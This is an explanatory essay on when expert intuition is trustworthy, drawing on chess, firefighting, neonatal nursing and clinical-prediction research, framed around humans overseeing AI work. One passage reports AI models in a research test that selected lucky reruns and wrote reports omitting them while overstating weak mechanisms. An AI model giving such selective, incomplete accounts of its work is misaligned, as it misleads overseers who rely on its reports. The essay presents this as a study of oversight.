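# When expert intuition can be trusted: validity, feedback and learnable regularities

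## What an intuitive judgment is, and why overseers of AI must rely on some

Intuitive expertise is the ability of experienced people to judge a situation correctly without working through it step by step. Psychologists have studied it in chess players, firefighters, nurses, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. They found that some judgments were remarkably accurate and others were worse than a simple formula, and that the experts' confidence was a poor guide to which was which. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from opposed research traditions, argued that an intuition is trustworthy to the extent that the setting is predictable and the judge has had a chance to learn its regularities. People who supervise AI systems now face a new version of the problem of when to trust intuition, because they have to make decisions about more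 work than they can check.

An intuitive judgment is one that comes to mind without the judge being aware of the cues or steps that produced it. For example, a friend says hello on the telephone, and the listener immediately thinks she is tired. Something in her voice, perhaps its pitch or pace, prompted the thought, but the listener did not note the pitch and then reason from it. A cue is an observable feature, such as pitch, that a judge responds to, knowingly or not. If the friend then mentions that she slept for three hours, the listener gets feedback, which is information about whether a past judgment was right.

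Professionals also make intuitive judgments, with higher stakes. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses were responding to cues in the infant, but at first they could not describe how they did it. The test results give them fairly clear feedback. Many occupations offer worse feedback. For example, an employer sees how the people it hired turn out but never learns how the ones it rejected would have done.

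Kahneman and Klein adopt an explanation of how intuition works from Herbert Simon, who studied skill in chess. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. On this account, the nurse who senses that an infant is ill is doing the same kind of thing as someone who hears fatigue in a voice, or a small child who sees that an animal is a dog and not a cat.

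Psychologists often use the name System 1 for thinking that is automatic and nearly effortless, and System 2 for thinking that is deliberate and takes work, such as multiplying 17 by 24 or checking whether a first impression was right. Both good and bad intuitive judgments come from System 1. Kahneman and Klein hold that people can't tell by feel whether an intuition is recognition built through long practice or a guess from a crude rule of thumb.

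### More work than anyone can check

An overseer is the person who decides whether an AI system's output is good enough to accept, reward or act on. Examples include an engineer who approves an AI-written change to a program and a researcher who reviews the experiments an AI agent ran overnight. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little or no human help.) The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* also includes people who audit models before release, monitor them in use or investigate incidents.

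Part of the overseer's difficulty is the volume of work to review. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Across successive generations of AI coding tools, up to autonomous agents, the number of code changes that developers recorded rose by a cumulative 180%, while the number of projects rose by 50% and releases by only 30%. The economists interpret this as a sign of human bottlenecks later in the process. They did not measure review itself, but Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% called review capacity the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor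 of AI code review sponsored the survey, so its figures deserve some caution.

The work can also be too hard for the person checking it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that human supervision scales badly both when an agent acts faster than a person can review and when it operates outside the reviewer's expertise. Experts can check the work carefully, but this is slow. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked the papers' own authors to grade the results. These graders had already spent months on the questions, but grading in such depth still takes days, so the study covered only two papers. Ordinary peer review is much less thorough. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, instructs its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not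 to verify every line.

Researchers have proposed several ways to extend human judgment, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, but it is uncertain how far any of them will extend it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI lab using such a protocol in production, and its authors know of no literature on scaling human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.

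### Where the splitting stops

One proposed remedy is decomposition, which means splitting a question into smaller ones that people can answer separately, then combining the answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how this would work for tasks that people judge badly as a whole. Humans would check easier subtasks, and the protocol would use their verdicts to judge the main task.

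In 2018, Ought, a non-profit research organisation, presented an ambitious version called factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains it with a thought experiment, which starts with all the questions a person could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. The person then gets 100 assistants, who are copies with the same ability and the same 15 minutes to think, but so fast that their answers arrive immediately. Each assistant also gets 100 assistants, which makes 10,000 in the second layer, and the pattern continues. Ought wanted to know which tasks, if any, would stay out of reach.

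In the version for real people, each worker sees a single question and can answer it, make notes or ask sub-questions. A different worker takes each sub-question and sees only the information that came with it. A budget limits how large the tree of questions can grow. An AI system could then learn to imitate the recorded steps, and any bad outcome would have to result from a series of steps that people had endorsed. Ought considered this a better starting point than training on results alone, but not a guarantee of good behaviour.

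Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* works through the multiplication 351 × 5019. The worker at the top asks for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950, and then asks for the sum of those two numbers and 5,019, which is 1,761,669. Another of Ought's questions is how many US dimes it would take to fill a bathtub. A worker might split that one as follows (the dime's volume is Ought's figure, and the other numbers are illustrative):

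- How many dimes would fill a bathtub?
  - What is the volume of a dime? *0.34 cubic centimetres*
  - What volume of metal would the full tub hold?
    - How large is the tub? *About 200 litres*
    - What share of a heap of loose coins is metal, and not gaps? *About 60%*

The tree gives roughly 353,000 dimes. Each answer in italics is a leaf judgment, an answer at the bottom of a decomposition that someone gives directly instead of splitting further. Anyone can look up the volume of a dime, but the 60% comes from a person who pictures a heap of coins and names a number. If that person had said 70%, the total would be about 412,000. The worker could split the packing question again, say by filling a jar with coins and weighing it, but then somebody has to judge that a jar is enough like a bathtub. Further splitting changes what the leaves are but does not eliminate them.

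Ought's notation shows the same thing. Let *H* be a human worker with 15 minutes, and let *f*(*x*, *n*) be a procedure that tackles task *x* with at most *n* calls to such workers. Without splitting the task, *f*(*x*, *n*) = *H*(*x*), so one person answers. With splitting, *f*(*x*, *n*) = *H*(*x*, *H*ₙ), where *H*ₙ stands for the other workers the first may consult, up to the limit. However large *n* is, an *H* performs every operation, including deciding how to split the task, answering the subtasks and combining the answers. Ought also considers a scheme in which a tree of workers decides each action that a single worker would otherwise have taken, but even this "still bottoms out at H", a person whose brain is "a black box to us".

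In *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (2020), Rafael Harth traces the limit of decomposition to how people think. Someone asked for 5 × 8 comes up with 40 without seeing the computation behind it. Harth calls such a step a primitive. It may be complicated inside the brain, but the thinker cannot break it down, so a decomposition can only put a person's primitives to use in a sensible order. People have different primitives. A computer scientist just knows that 2¹⁰ is 1024. Someone else has to double 2 repeatedly, and may need to get from 512 to 1024 by way of 500 + 500 and 12 + 12, each of which is also a primitive. A professional chess player has primitives that turn a position into an estimate of how promising it is.

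Harth thinks new primitives usually come from talent and long experience with many instances of a problem, and a scheme made of 15-minute steps gives workers no time to gain that experience. If the workers are already experts, the scheme starts with a respectable stock of primitives but cannot add much to it. If that is right, a decomposition relies on intuition that was trained elsewhere and can be no better than that intuition. Harth also claims that all thinking is like this, and that people say "intuition" only when they cannot explain a result afterwards. The argument about decomposition does not depend on this broader claim, and a nurse who later works out which signs she was responding to still made an intuitive judgment at the bedside.

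Decomposition can still work despite this. The product of 5 and 8 is also a leaf, but it causes no concern because any number of people can work it out independently and compare answers. Questions are more worrying when their leaves remain large and hard to compare. In 2018, Ought identified some likely difficult cases. One was a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook, which a reader normally solves with habits built up over the earlier chapters. Another was fact-checking, where people seem to adjust their picture of the world using rules of thumb that they struggle to put into words.

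Some later evidence supports this worry. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a result in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception by an AI assistant. The subtasks brought out what a conversation was about, but no one in the process was still assessing whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

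### A report that feels wrong

Suppose an overseer has spent years training language models. An AI agent compares a new training method with the standard one and reports that the new method scores four points higher. The tables add up, the code runs, and the paragraph on limitations is sensible. The overseer reads the report and feels that something is off, but cannot say what.

Some reports would deserve such a feeling. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two AI models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better training technique. Both models struggled and reran nearly identical training runs, which let lucky variation make a useless method look better. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described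 in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A human would have to check all of the research carefully to know what it was worth.

Decomposition would help only if someone asked the right sub-question. An overseer who split such a report into statements and checked each one might pass them all, because the fault lay in what the report left out. Asking how many runs the agent did and which ones it kept would quickly expose the problem. But someone has to think of asking that, and a vague sense that the numbers look too good may prompt them to. The same sense might equally come from something irrelevant to the result, such as an unfamiliar prose style or a dislike of the method.

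A feeling of this kind is evidence of a fault if it arises more often when a report is faulty than when it is sound. Suppose 20 of every 100 reports have a serious fault, and the overseer feels uneasy about 12 of those 20 and 16 of the 80 sound ones. Of the 28 reports that cause unease, 12 are faulty, so a report that causes unease has a 43% chance of being faulty, compared with 20% for reports overall. That is too low to reject the report immediately but high enough to justify spending an afternoon checking the logs. If the overseer instead felt uneasy about 60% of faulty reports and 60% of sound ones, the chance of a fault would remain 20% even if the feeling were just as vivid.

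Overseers seldom know these rates for themselves. If they dismiss every such feeling, they lose whatever they have learned from years of training models, but if they act on every one, they will reject good work for bad reasons. They therefore need to know when the feeling is evidence.

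## The case for trained intuition: chess, firefighting and neonatal nursing

Researchers in naturalistic decision making, who study how experienced people decide under real working conditions, would take the overseer's unease seriously. They think such a feeling often comes from skill that the expert has built up over years and cannot easily describe. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) lists the features of the settings they study: conditions keep changing, people must react as events unfold, goals are poorly defined, and the people involved know the work. Most earlier research on decisions took place in laboratories, where little of this was true.

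### What chess masters see

The approach grew out of work on chess by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in the 1940s. He expected strong players to think differently from weaker ones. According to Chase and Simon's *Perception in Chess* (1973), however, he found no gross difference in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. Masters were very good at thinking of the right moves, while weaker players spent a lot of time working out the consequences of bad ones.

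De Groot found that masters could rebuild a chess position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds, while weaker players could not. When the same number of pieces stood on random squares, the masters' advantage disappeared, so they did not simply have better memories.

Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. They used positions from about 20 moves into real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board. After one look, the master put about 16 pieces back on the correct squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were arranged at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

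Short-term memory holds only about five items, so a master who remembers 20 pieces must be storing them in groups of four or five, which Chase and Simon called chunks. They argued that years of practice turn slow, conscious reasoning into fast perception, and that masters are right to say they "see" the correct move.

Chess masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, according to Kahneman and Klein, and take about a decade of serious play to acquire them. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, describe 50,000 as an order-of-magnitude estimate, comparable to the vocabulary of a college-educated person. The psychologist Holding had argued that the true number could be less than half that, because a player might store a pattern once and recognise it in either colour and anywhere on the board.

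Gobet and Simon tested whether chess players store patterns together with their location by showing them mirror images of real positions. Swapping left and right preserves every attack and defence, so players who stored only the relations between pieces should have remembered the reflected positions as well as the originals. But players remembered the reflected positions less well. So did a computer program that had learned patterns from grandmaster games, with recall falling from about 65% of the pieces to 53%. Gobet and Simon concluded that players do store location with each pattern, and that the usual estimate of how many patterns they store did not need revising.

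Simon drew on chess research in defining intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", a definition Kahneman and Klein adopted. On this view, the chess master's intuition is not mysterious, and other people could acquire similar intuition in their own fields.

The recall experiments support this only indirectly, since they measure memory for positions, not the quality of moves. In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues asked players for the first move that came to mind, then for other candidates and a final choice. Among players below the highest level, the first move was not clearly better than later ones, although intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones. Most experienced players may not be skilled enough for their first idea to be reliably good.

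### One option at a time

In 1985, Gary Klein's research company began studying fireground commanders, the officers who decide where to send crews and equipment at a fire. The US Army funded the work to learn how people make decisions under extreme time pressure. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 officers about 32 difficult or unusual incidents. The officers had an average of 23 years' experience.

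Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then built a timeline and went back over it, asking what the officer had noticed at each point, what else the officer could have done, and why the officer had chosen one action over another. They identified 156 decision points, moments when at least two courses of action were possible. The officers had made 132 of these decisions in less than a minute.

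The commanders compared options at fewer than 12% of the decision points. At 127 of the 156, they recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew what to do, often without feeling that they had made a decision. The researchers had guessed that commanders in such a hurry would compare only two options, and had considered even that a radical hypothesis. The interviewers looked first for signs of calculation and comparison, so they probably did not lead the commanders to report recognition.

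However, the proportion depends on what counts as a decision. When officers could not think of an alternative, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, or suggested something themselves. The count also included trivial decisions. Klein's chapter in the 1993 book reports lower figures from later studies of harder decisions. Experienced fireground commanders relied on recognition for 58% of these decisions, less experienced commanders for 46%, and managers of forest fires for 51%. Design engineers, who were under no time pressure, did so for 60%. These studies classed a decision as analytical if there was any sign of a comparison, so the figures may understate recognition, but experts still weighed alternatives in a large share of decisions.

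Klein called his explanation the recognition-primed decision model. When commanders recognise a type of situation, they know which goals are realistic, which cues matter, what should happen next and how people typically respond. In the simplest case, they make the typical response immediately. If they have time, they first imagine carrying it out and look for problems. They adopt the option if it seems to work, modify it if it nearly works, and otherwise move on to the next most typical one. They stop at the first option that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. They also keep checking events against their expectations, and a surprise is a sign that they may have misread the situation.

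In one rescue from the fireground study, the commander went through most of these steps. A semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a sign on a highway overpass, while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. The woman was face down, and when he imagined turning her over, he saw that it would endanger both her and the crew. Attaching the harness from behind would have strained her back. He then considered a strap, another standard device, but it had the same problem, and he could not think of another way to use it that was simple enough to explain to the crew. Finally he remembered the belt firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which is easy to fasten from behind. He considered all these options within a minute of arriving and never compared one with another.

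The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, so it was too big for the woman and she slipped through it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander's method had produced a plausible plan very quickly, but he had not accounted for her size when he simulated it mentally. Only later did he realise that he could have secured her more simply, with a rope tied to her wrists.

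Another case is closer to that of the overseer with a suspicious report. A firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water did not have its usual effect, and the house was becoming intensely hot but was very quiet. He didn't know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he was responding to a mismatch, because the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not fit together as they normally do. If so, he could tell that something was wrong without a theory of what it was. The story is persuasive, but it is one officer's memory of a hunch that turned out well, and it doesn't show how often similar hunches have led officers to evacuate safe houses.

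### Finding the nurses' cues

In a 1993 paper, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied neonatal nurses who could detect infections before blood tests did. According to Kahneman and Klein, the researchers identified the cues the nurses used by asking them about specific incidents. Some of the cues had not appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who relied on knowledge of adult patients could have been misled.

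*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) used the same interview method to study a different illness, necrotizing enterocolitis. The infection destroys part of the bowel and kills 20% to 40% of the infants who develop it. Militello interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses and five with one to three years in neonatal intensive care. Each nurse recalled an infant they had correctly suspected of having the disease. The interviewer drew up a timeline of the case and asked what the nurse had noticed and thought at each stage. The nurses also described cases in which they had wrongly suspected the disease or missed its early signs.

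Textbooks tended to list the signs without separating early ones from late ones. The early signs, such as a swelling abdomen or traces of blood in the stool, are hard to interpret because almost any infant in intensive care will show some of them at some point. Militello found that experienced nurses looked at combinations and at how they changed over time:

- One or two early digestive signs made them watch the infant more closely.
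- Two or more, together with signs of infection such as a change in colour or activity, usually made them call a doctor or the nurse in charge.
- A late sign, such as a discoloured or hard abdomen, meant that the infant needed attention immediately.

The interviews turned part of an intuition into something other people could learn and check. After the earlier infection study, Crandall and Gamblian had confirmed its findings with nurses at a different hospital, then created a training programme for new nurses that spread widely through the profession.

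Agreement between hospitals makes it less likely that the cues were one ward's folklore, but nurses can agree and still be wrong. A direct test would record nurses' suspicions before the blood results arrived, then count the correct suspicions, false alarms and missed infections. Militello collected stories of all three kinds but did not report such a count. Under an earlier grant listed in the research-funding database Grantome, experienced and novice nurses were to evaluate the validity of the decision profiles from the interviews, which would also have checked nurses' judgment against that of other nurses.

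### How do we know they were experts?

The main objection to this research tradition is that its researchers usually identify experts by asking their colleagues, and then rely on the experts' memories of what they did. Nurse managers nominated Militello's 14 experts, for example. People may admire a colleague for confidence or long service, and experts may be more likely to remember the hunches that came true. Research on chess avoids much of this problem because players have ratings based on wins and losses, but few other professions have a comparable measure.

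The fireground researchers studied how commanders made decisions, not whether those decisions were correct, and they offered their data as a source of hypotheses rather than firm proof of the model. Five of the 32 incidents they collected included a disappointing outcome, and some contained errors of judgment.

Kahneman and Klein defend peer judgment, pointing out that it can distinguish a highly competent commander from a mediocre one with the same number of years on the job. Beyond a good reputation, they require a consensus among colleagues and evidence that the consensus reflects real performance, such as fires that spread less when a particular captain is in charge. This is a reasonable standard where colleagues can see the results of each other's work. The nominations in Militello's study are harder to interpret, because the nominated experts and the less experienced nurses used much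 the same strategies. She suggested that two years might be enough to learn these strategies, but the groups may also have differed in accuracy in ways that interviews could not reveal.

Naturalistic researchers also reply that they have studied failure from the beginning. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the US Navy's most technologically advanced ships, accidentally shot down an Iranian passenger plane. Naturalistic researchers investigated the incident in detail, and the Navy started a research programme on decision making under stress. Kahneman and Klein credit the disaster with bringing the movement together. In 1989, about 30 researchers held the workshop that led to *Decision Making in Action*.

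Their theory also helps predict when experts will fail. The fireground study included a huge fire at an oil pumping station, unlike anything the local fire chiefs had seen. With no familiar type of situation to recognise, they argued over options for two days and spent a third day just planning. One said that "our heads were like stone". Consultants with experience of such fires immediately saw what to do. In this case, at least, the chiefs knew the fire was beyond their expertise.

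In his 1993 chapter, Klein warned that recognition can lead to tunnel vision and self-deception when people must anticipate the worst thing an enemy might do. Collins (2019) reports in *Gary Klein's Sources of Power* that Klein later reviewed 25 decisions with poor outcomes and attributed 16 of them to lack of experience. The next most common cause was lack of information, followed by noticing a problem but explaining it away during mental simulation.

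This review is a reply to the charge that the tradition ignores mistakes, but it cannot show how often experienced people are right because it began with decisions that had gone badly. Blaming bad decisions on inexperience can also become circular. If researchers infer from the failure itself that someone lacked the relevant experience, no failure can count against expert intuition. To avoid this, they would need to measure experience before they knew the outcome.

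Collins also questions whether novices are the right benchmark for experts. Klein's evidence that experience turns into expertise is largely that novices are lost in situations that experts can handle. An expert could easily outperform a novice and still do worse than someone with basic training, or than a simple statistical rule. Klein's critics preferred to compare experts with such rules.

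## The case against trusting the expert's sense of knowing

Many of those critics work in the heuristics and biases tradition. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives a quick answer to a hard question, and a bias is an error that people keep making in the same direction. Kahneman and Klein describe the first study in this tradition, which Kahneman ran with Amos Tversky in 1969. Kahneman and Tversky asked experienced methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many participants various experiments would need. These experts knew the rules for choosing a sample size, but they chose badly when they answered by feel. Kahneman and Tversky advised researchers to calculate the sample size instead.

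Heuristics and biases researchers accept that some experts have real skill, but they doubt that experts can tell from a feeling of certainty whether a particular judgment came from that skill.

### The soldiers at the wall

In the mid-1950s, Kahneman did his national service in the Israeli army's psychology branch, where he helped assess candidates for officer training. In *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, Kahneman (2011) describes one of the tests. Eight soldiers who had never met had to carry a long log to a wall about six feet high and get the whole group over it. Nobody could touch the wall, and the log could not touch the wall or the ground. If they broke a rule, they had to start again.

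Kahneman and a colleague noted who took charge, who stopped trying after the group rejected his idea, and who berated a comrade for a mistake. They felt they were seeing each man's true nature. They predicted that one soldier would be a star and another would never make it, and rarely had doubts.

Every few months, Daniel Kahneman and his fellow assessors in the Israeli army compared their predictions about officer candidates with the opinions of commanders at the officer-training school. The predictions were barely better than guesses. This discouraged the assessors for a while, but when they watched the next group of candidates lift a log in the group exercise, the men's characters seemed as obvious as ever. The experience reminded Kahneman of visual illusions, which still look convincing to someone who knows they are false. He called it the illusion of validity, which means having more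 confidence in a judgment than its accuracy justifies.

Kahneman published this account more than 50 years later and gives no figures for accuracy. The assessors could check their predictions only for soldiers the army had admitted. Ranking people within a selected group is harder than separating them from much weaker candidates, so the assessors may have been better than the feedback suggested. But they believed the feedback, and it still hardly affected their confidence about the next soldier.

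Kahneman attributes confidence mostly to how coherent a story is and how easily it comes to mind. A soldier who gives orders, encourages the others and leads them over a wall looks like a natural leader. But all three observations come from the same hour, and he may have taken charge only because he was standing near the wall. An assessor who counts them as separate pieces of evidence will be too confident.

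More information can make people more overconfident. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp in which people read a case study. As they read more of it, the gap between their estimated and true accuracy grew. In another experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. Only 53% of the answers were correct. Across a series of these experiments, people were 65% to 70% confident when they were right about half the time.

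Whole organisations can have the same illusion. A firm that managed money for wealthy clients gave Kahneman the results of about 25 investment advisers over eight years. If some advisers were more skilled than others, they should have tended to rank higher year after year. Kahneman compared the rankings for all 28 pairs of years and found an average correlation of 0.01, which means almost no relationship. The firm had been basing bonuses largely on luck. Its executives did not dispute the analysis, but Kahneman was sure they would carry on as before.

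### Answering an easier question

Kahneman and Klein give an example of how a wrong answer can feel obvious. Julie is about to graduate from university, and she could read fluently at the age of four. What is her grade point average? Most people immediately think of a number, usually one about as impressive as her early reading. If they think her reading put her in the top 5% of children, they choose a grade average in the top 5% of students.

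Psychologists use the term attribute substitution for answering an easier question in place of a hard one. Asked to estimate a student's grades, for example, people judge how impressive her reading was and convert that judgment to the grade scale. They do this automatically and don't notice the switch.

Early reading predicts university grades only weakly, but people who guess an early reader's grades by intuition treat it as a much stronger cue, so they guess too high. Suppose, for illustration, that the average grade is 3.1, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and that the correlation between early reading and later grades is 0.3. A child at the 95th percentile for reading is about 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. Someone who simply matches the two scales will guess 3.1 + 1.64 × 0.4, or about 3.8. The best prediction moves only 0.3 times as far from the average, to 3.1 + 0.3 × 1.64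 × 0.4, or about 3.3.

Kahneman thinks the army assessors made the same mistake. The army wanted to know how a soldier would perform in training and combat, and the assessors answered by judging how he had performed at the wall.

Intuition can also go wrong when people estimate quantities. Kahneman and Klein give the example of asking one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another whether it costs more or less than $30,000. When both groups then estimate the average price, their answers can be expected to differ by as much as $35,000. The higher figure makes people think of Mercedes and BMWs, while the lower one is more likely to make them think of Volkswagens. People confidently deny that the first number affected them. A worker estimating a figure for one leaf of a decomposition tree may likewise be influenced by a number that happened to appear in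 the question.

People often fail to check an intuitive answer even when checking is easy. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. About half of students at universities such as MIT and Harvard gave the wrong answer, as did up to 90% at less selective ones.

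Heuristics are often useful, and Kahneman and Klein agree that most intuitive judgments are good ones.

### Experts against formulas

These examples involve either puzzles or tasks that perhaps nobody is skilled at. A fairer test compares experts' accuracy at their own work with that of a simple formula. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts, mostly clinical psychologists, were tested this way on predicting outcomes such as academic success, relapse and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the experts had, but they were more accurate in almost every case. Meehl thought one reason was that clinicians discussing an individual patient neglected base rates, meaning how common an outcome is among people in general.

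Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined 136 studies comparing experts with formulas, mostly from psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63, experts in eight, and there was no difference in the other 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

These numbers are weaker evidence about intuition than they may seem. Experts did at least as well as the formula in 73 of the 136 studies, and where they tied, the two may both have been very accurate. The experts were also not always relying on intuition. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl count anything based on informal reflection as clinical judgment, including discussion with colleagues at a case conference. The studies do show that years of training and extra information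 rarely gave professionals an advantage over a formula.

In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. The patients had already been diagnosed independently. For each clinician, Goldberg built a formula that weighted the scales to reproduce that clinician's judgments, not the correct diagnoses. When the clinicians and their formulas judged new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

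Kahneman and Klein see inconsistency as the only plausible explanation. A clinician who sees the same test scores twice may reach different conclusions because of tiredness, mood or the previous case. Suppose a clinician judges 100 patients twice and changes the diagnosis for 20. At least one of the two diagnoses must be wrong for each of those 20, so at least 20 of the 200 judgments are wrong. However much the clinician knows, their accuracy can't be higher than 90%.

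The same reasoning shows how a formula that copies a clinician's way of weighing the scales can outperform the clinician. Suppose the clinician's usual rule would correlate 0.40 with the true diagnoses if the clinician followed it perfectly, but the clinician's actual judgments correlate only 0.75 with the rule. If the departures from the rule are random, those judgments correlate 0.40 × 0.75, or 0.30, with the true diagnoses. The formula follows the rule every time, so its correlation remains 0.40.

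Some departures from a rule may be wise, as when a clinician spots an unusual combination of scores that the rule ignores. Goldberg's clinicians didn't do this often enough to beat their formulas. But they worked only from test scores, so the result doesn't show what they might have noticed if they had met the patients. The neonatal nurses, by contrast, observed the infants directly.

The exact weights in a formula matter little. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) presents evidence that formulas beat clinical intuition even when every factor has the same weight or someone chooses the weights by intuition. This holds for predicting a numerical result, such as a student's grade average, from other numbers. Experts may therefore know which factors matter and still lose accuracy when they combine them in their heads. In a large review, Karelaia and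 Hogarth (2008) used the lens model, a standard way of comparing how judges and outcomes each relate to the same cues, and also attributed much of the formulas' advantage to consistency.

### How confidence survives experience

A clinician who is often wrong may never notice. Einhorn and Hogarth (1978) explain why in *Confidence in Judgment*. Their argument concerns decisions such as hiring, where the person deciding sees only what happens to the accepted cases.

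Suppose 100 people apply for a job, and 80 of them would do it well. The manager who chooses between them has no skill at all, and might as well be picking names out of a hat. The manager hires 50 applicants, and on average the results look like this:

| | Would do well | Would do badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Rejected | 40 | 10 | 50 |

If a manager hires 50 of 100 applicants and 40 of them succeed, the manager's hit rate looks like 80%. But the manager never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. If 40 of those 50 would also have succeeded, the manager made the right decision about only 50 of the 100 applicants, by hiring 40 good ones and rejecting 10 bad ones, which is about as many as flipping a coin would get right.

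The apparent hit rate comes entirely from the base rate. If only 20 of the 100 applicants were suitable, the same manager would see 10 successes among 50 hires and might start to have doubts. Two people with no skill could therefore reach opposite opinions of their own judgment just because they recruit for different jobs.

Being hired can also make an applicant more likely to succeed. Suppose the company trains everyone it hires, and the training helps five of the 10 employees who would have failed to succeed instead. The manager now sees 45 of 50 hires succeed. Even a manager who knew that 80% of applicants were suitable might take a 90% success rate as proof of skill at choosing employees.

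*Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981) describes a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service, they leave bigger tips, and he concludes that he was right, though the better service may have caused the bigger tips. To find out whether he has any skill, he would have to serve some of the promising customers badly and some of the others well. If his judgment is good, the experiment will cost him money. A manager could run a similar test by hiring a few applicants who seemed unsuitable, but few companies would want to pay for it.

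Einhorn and Hogarth used a formal model to show that people could learn to be overconfident under a wide range of conditions. The model does not show how often this happens in real occupations, or explain why the army assessors stayed confident after getting discouraging feedback about the soldiers they had accepted. People can fail to learn because feedback is missing or because they do not apply it to the case at hand.

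Even quick and complete feedback may not be enough. *Expertise* describes a 1991 experiment in which 72 business students played 20 rounds of a game about buying a company. In the usual version, the company is worth anything from $0 to $100 to its owner, who knows the value, and 50% more to the buyer, who does not. The owner accepts any offer at or above what the company is worth to them. If a buyer's offer of $60 succeeds, the company must be worth between $0 and $60 to the owner, or $30 on average. It is then worth an average of $45 to the buyer, who loses $15 on average. Any other positive offer also loses money on average, so the best offer is $0.

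The students saw the result after every round, but only five of the 72 worked this out. This may be partly because a third of successful purchases at $60 make a profit, which can easily seem encouraging. Twenty rounds is also very little practice compared with a career.

### The reply: these were noisy tasks

Kahneman and Klein point out that the studies comparing experts with formulas mostly involved noisy or very complex situations, in which the available cues were only weakly related to the outcome. They therefore reject the conclusion that experts are simply bad at judgment. The formulas were often wrong too, just less often than the experts. Formulas have an advantage in such situations because statistical analysis is better than people at finding weak cues, and a formula uses those cues the same way every time.

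They also observe that none of these studies produced a "smoking gun", a case in which clinicians missed a highly reliable cue that the formula found. They would not expect one, because people usually learn simple, reliable cues if they have enough experience and rapid feedback. They make an exception for what Hogarth calls wicked environments, where feedback is misleading. If this is right, the failures of clinical psychologists are no reason to distrust a nurse who responds to strong signs of infection.

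The reply is persuasive about how far the studies generalise, but two of Kahneman and Klein's own examples complicate it. They describe medicine as a fairly predictable field, yet formulas had some of their largest advantages in diagnosing throat infections and gastrointestinal disorders. A profession can evidently include both predictable and unpredictable tasks. Kahneman and Klein also mention baseball scouts, who had plenty of opportunity to learn but often overlooked important variables and gave too much weight to a player's appearance.

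The reply also does not address the evidence about confidence. Clinicians in noisy settings did not feel that their cues were weak, and the army assessors felt certain even after they had seen their own record. Experts often feel strongly certain both where they are skilled and where they are not.

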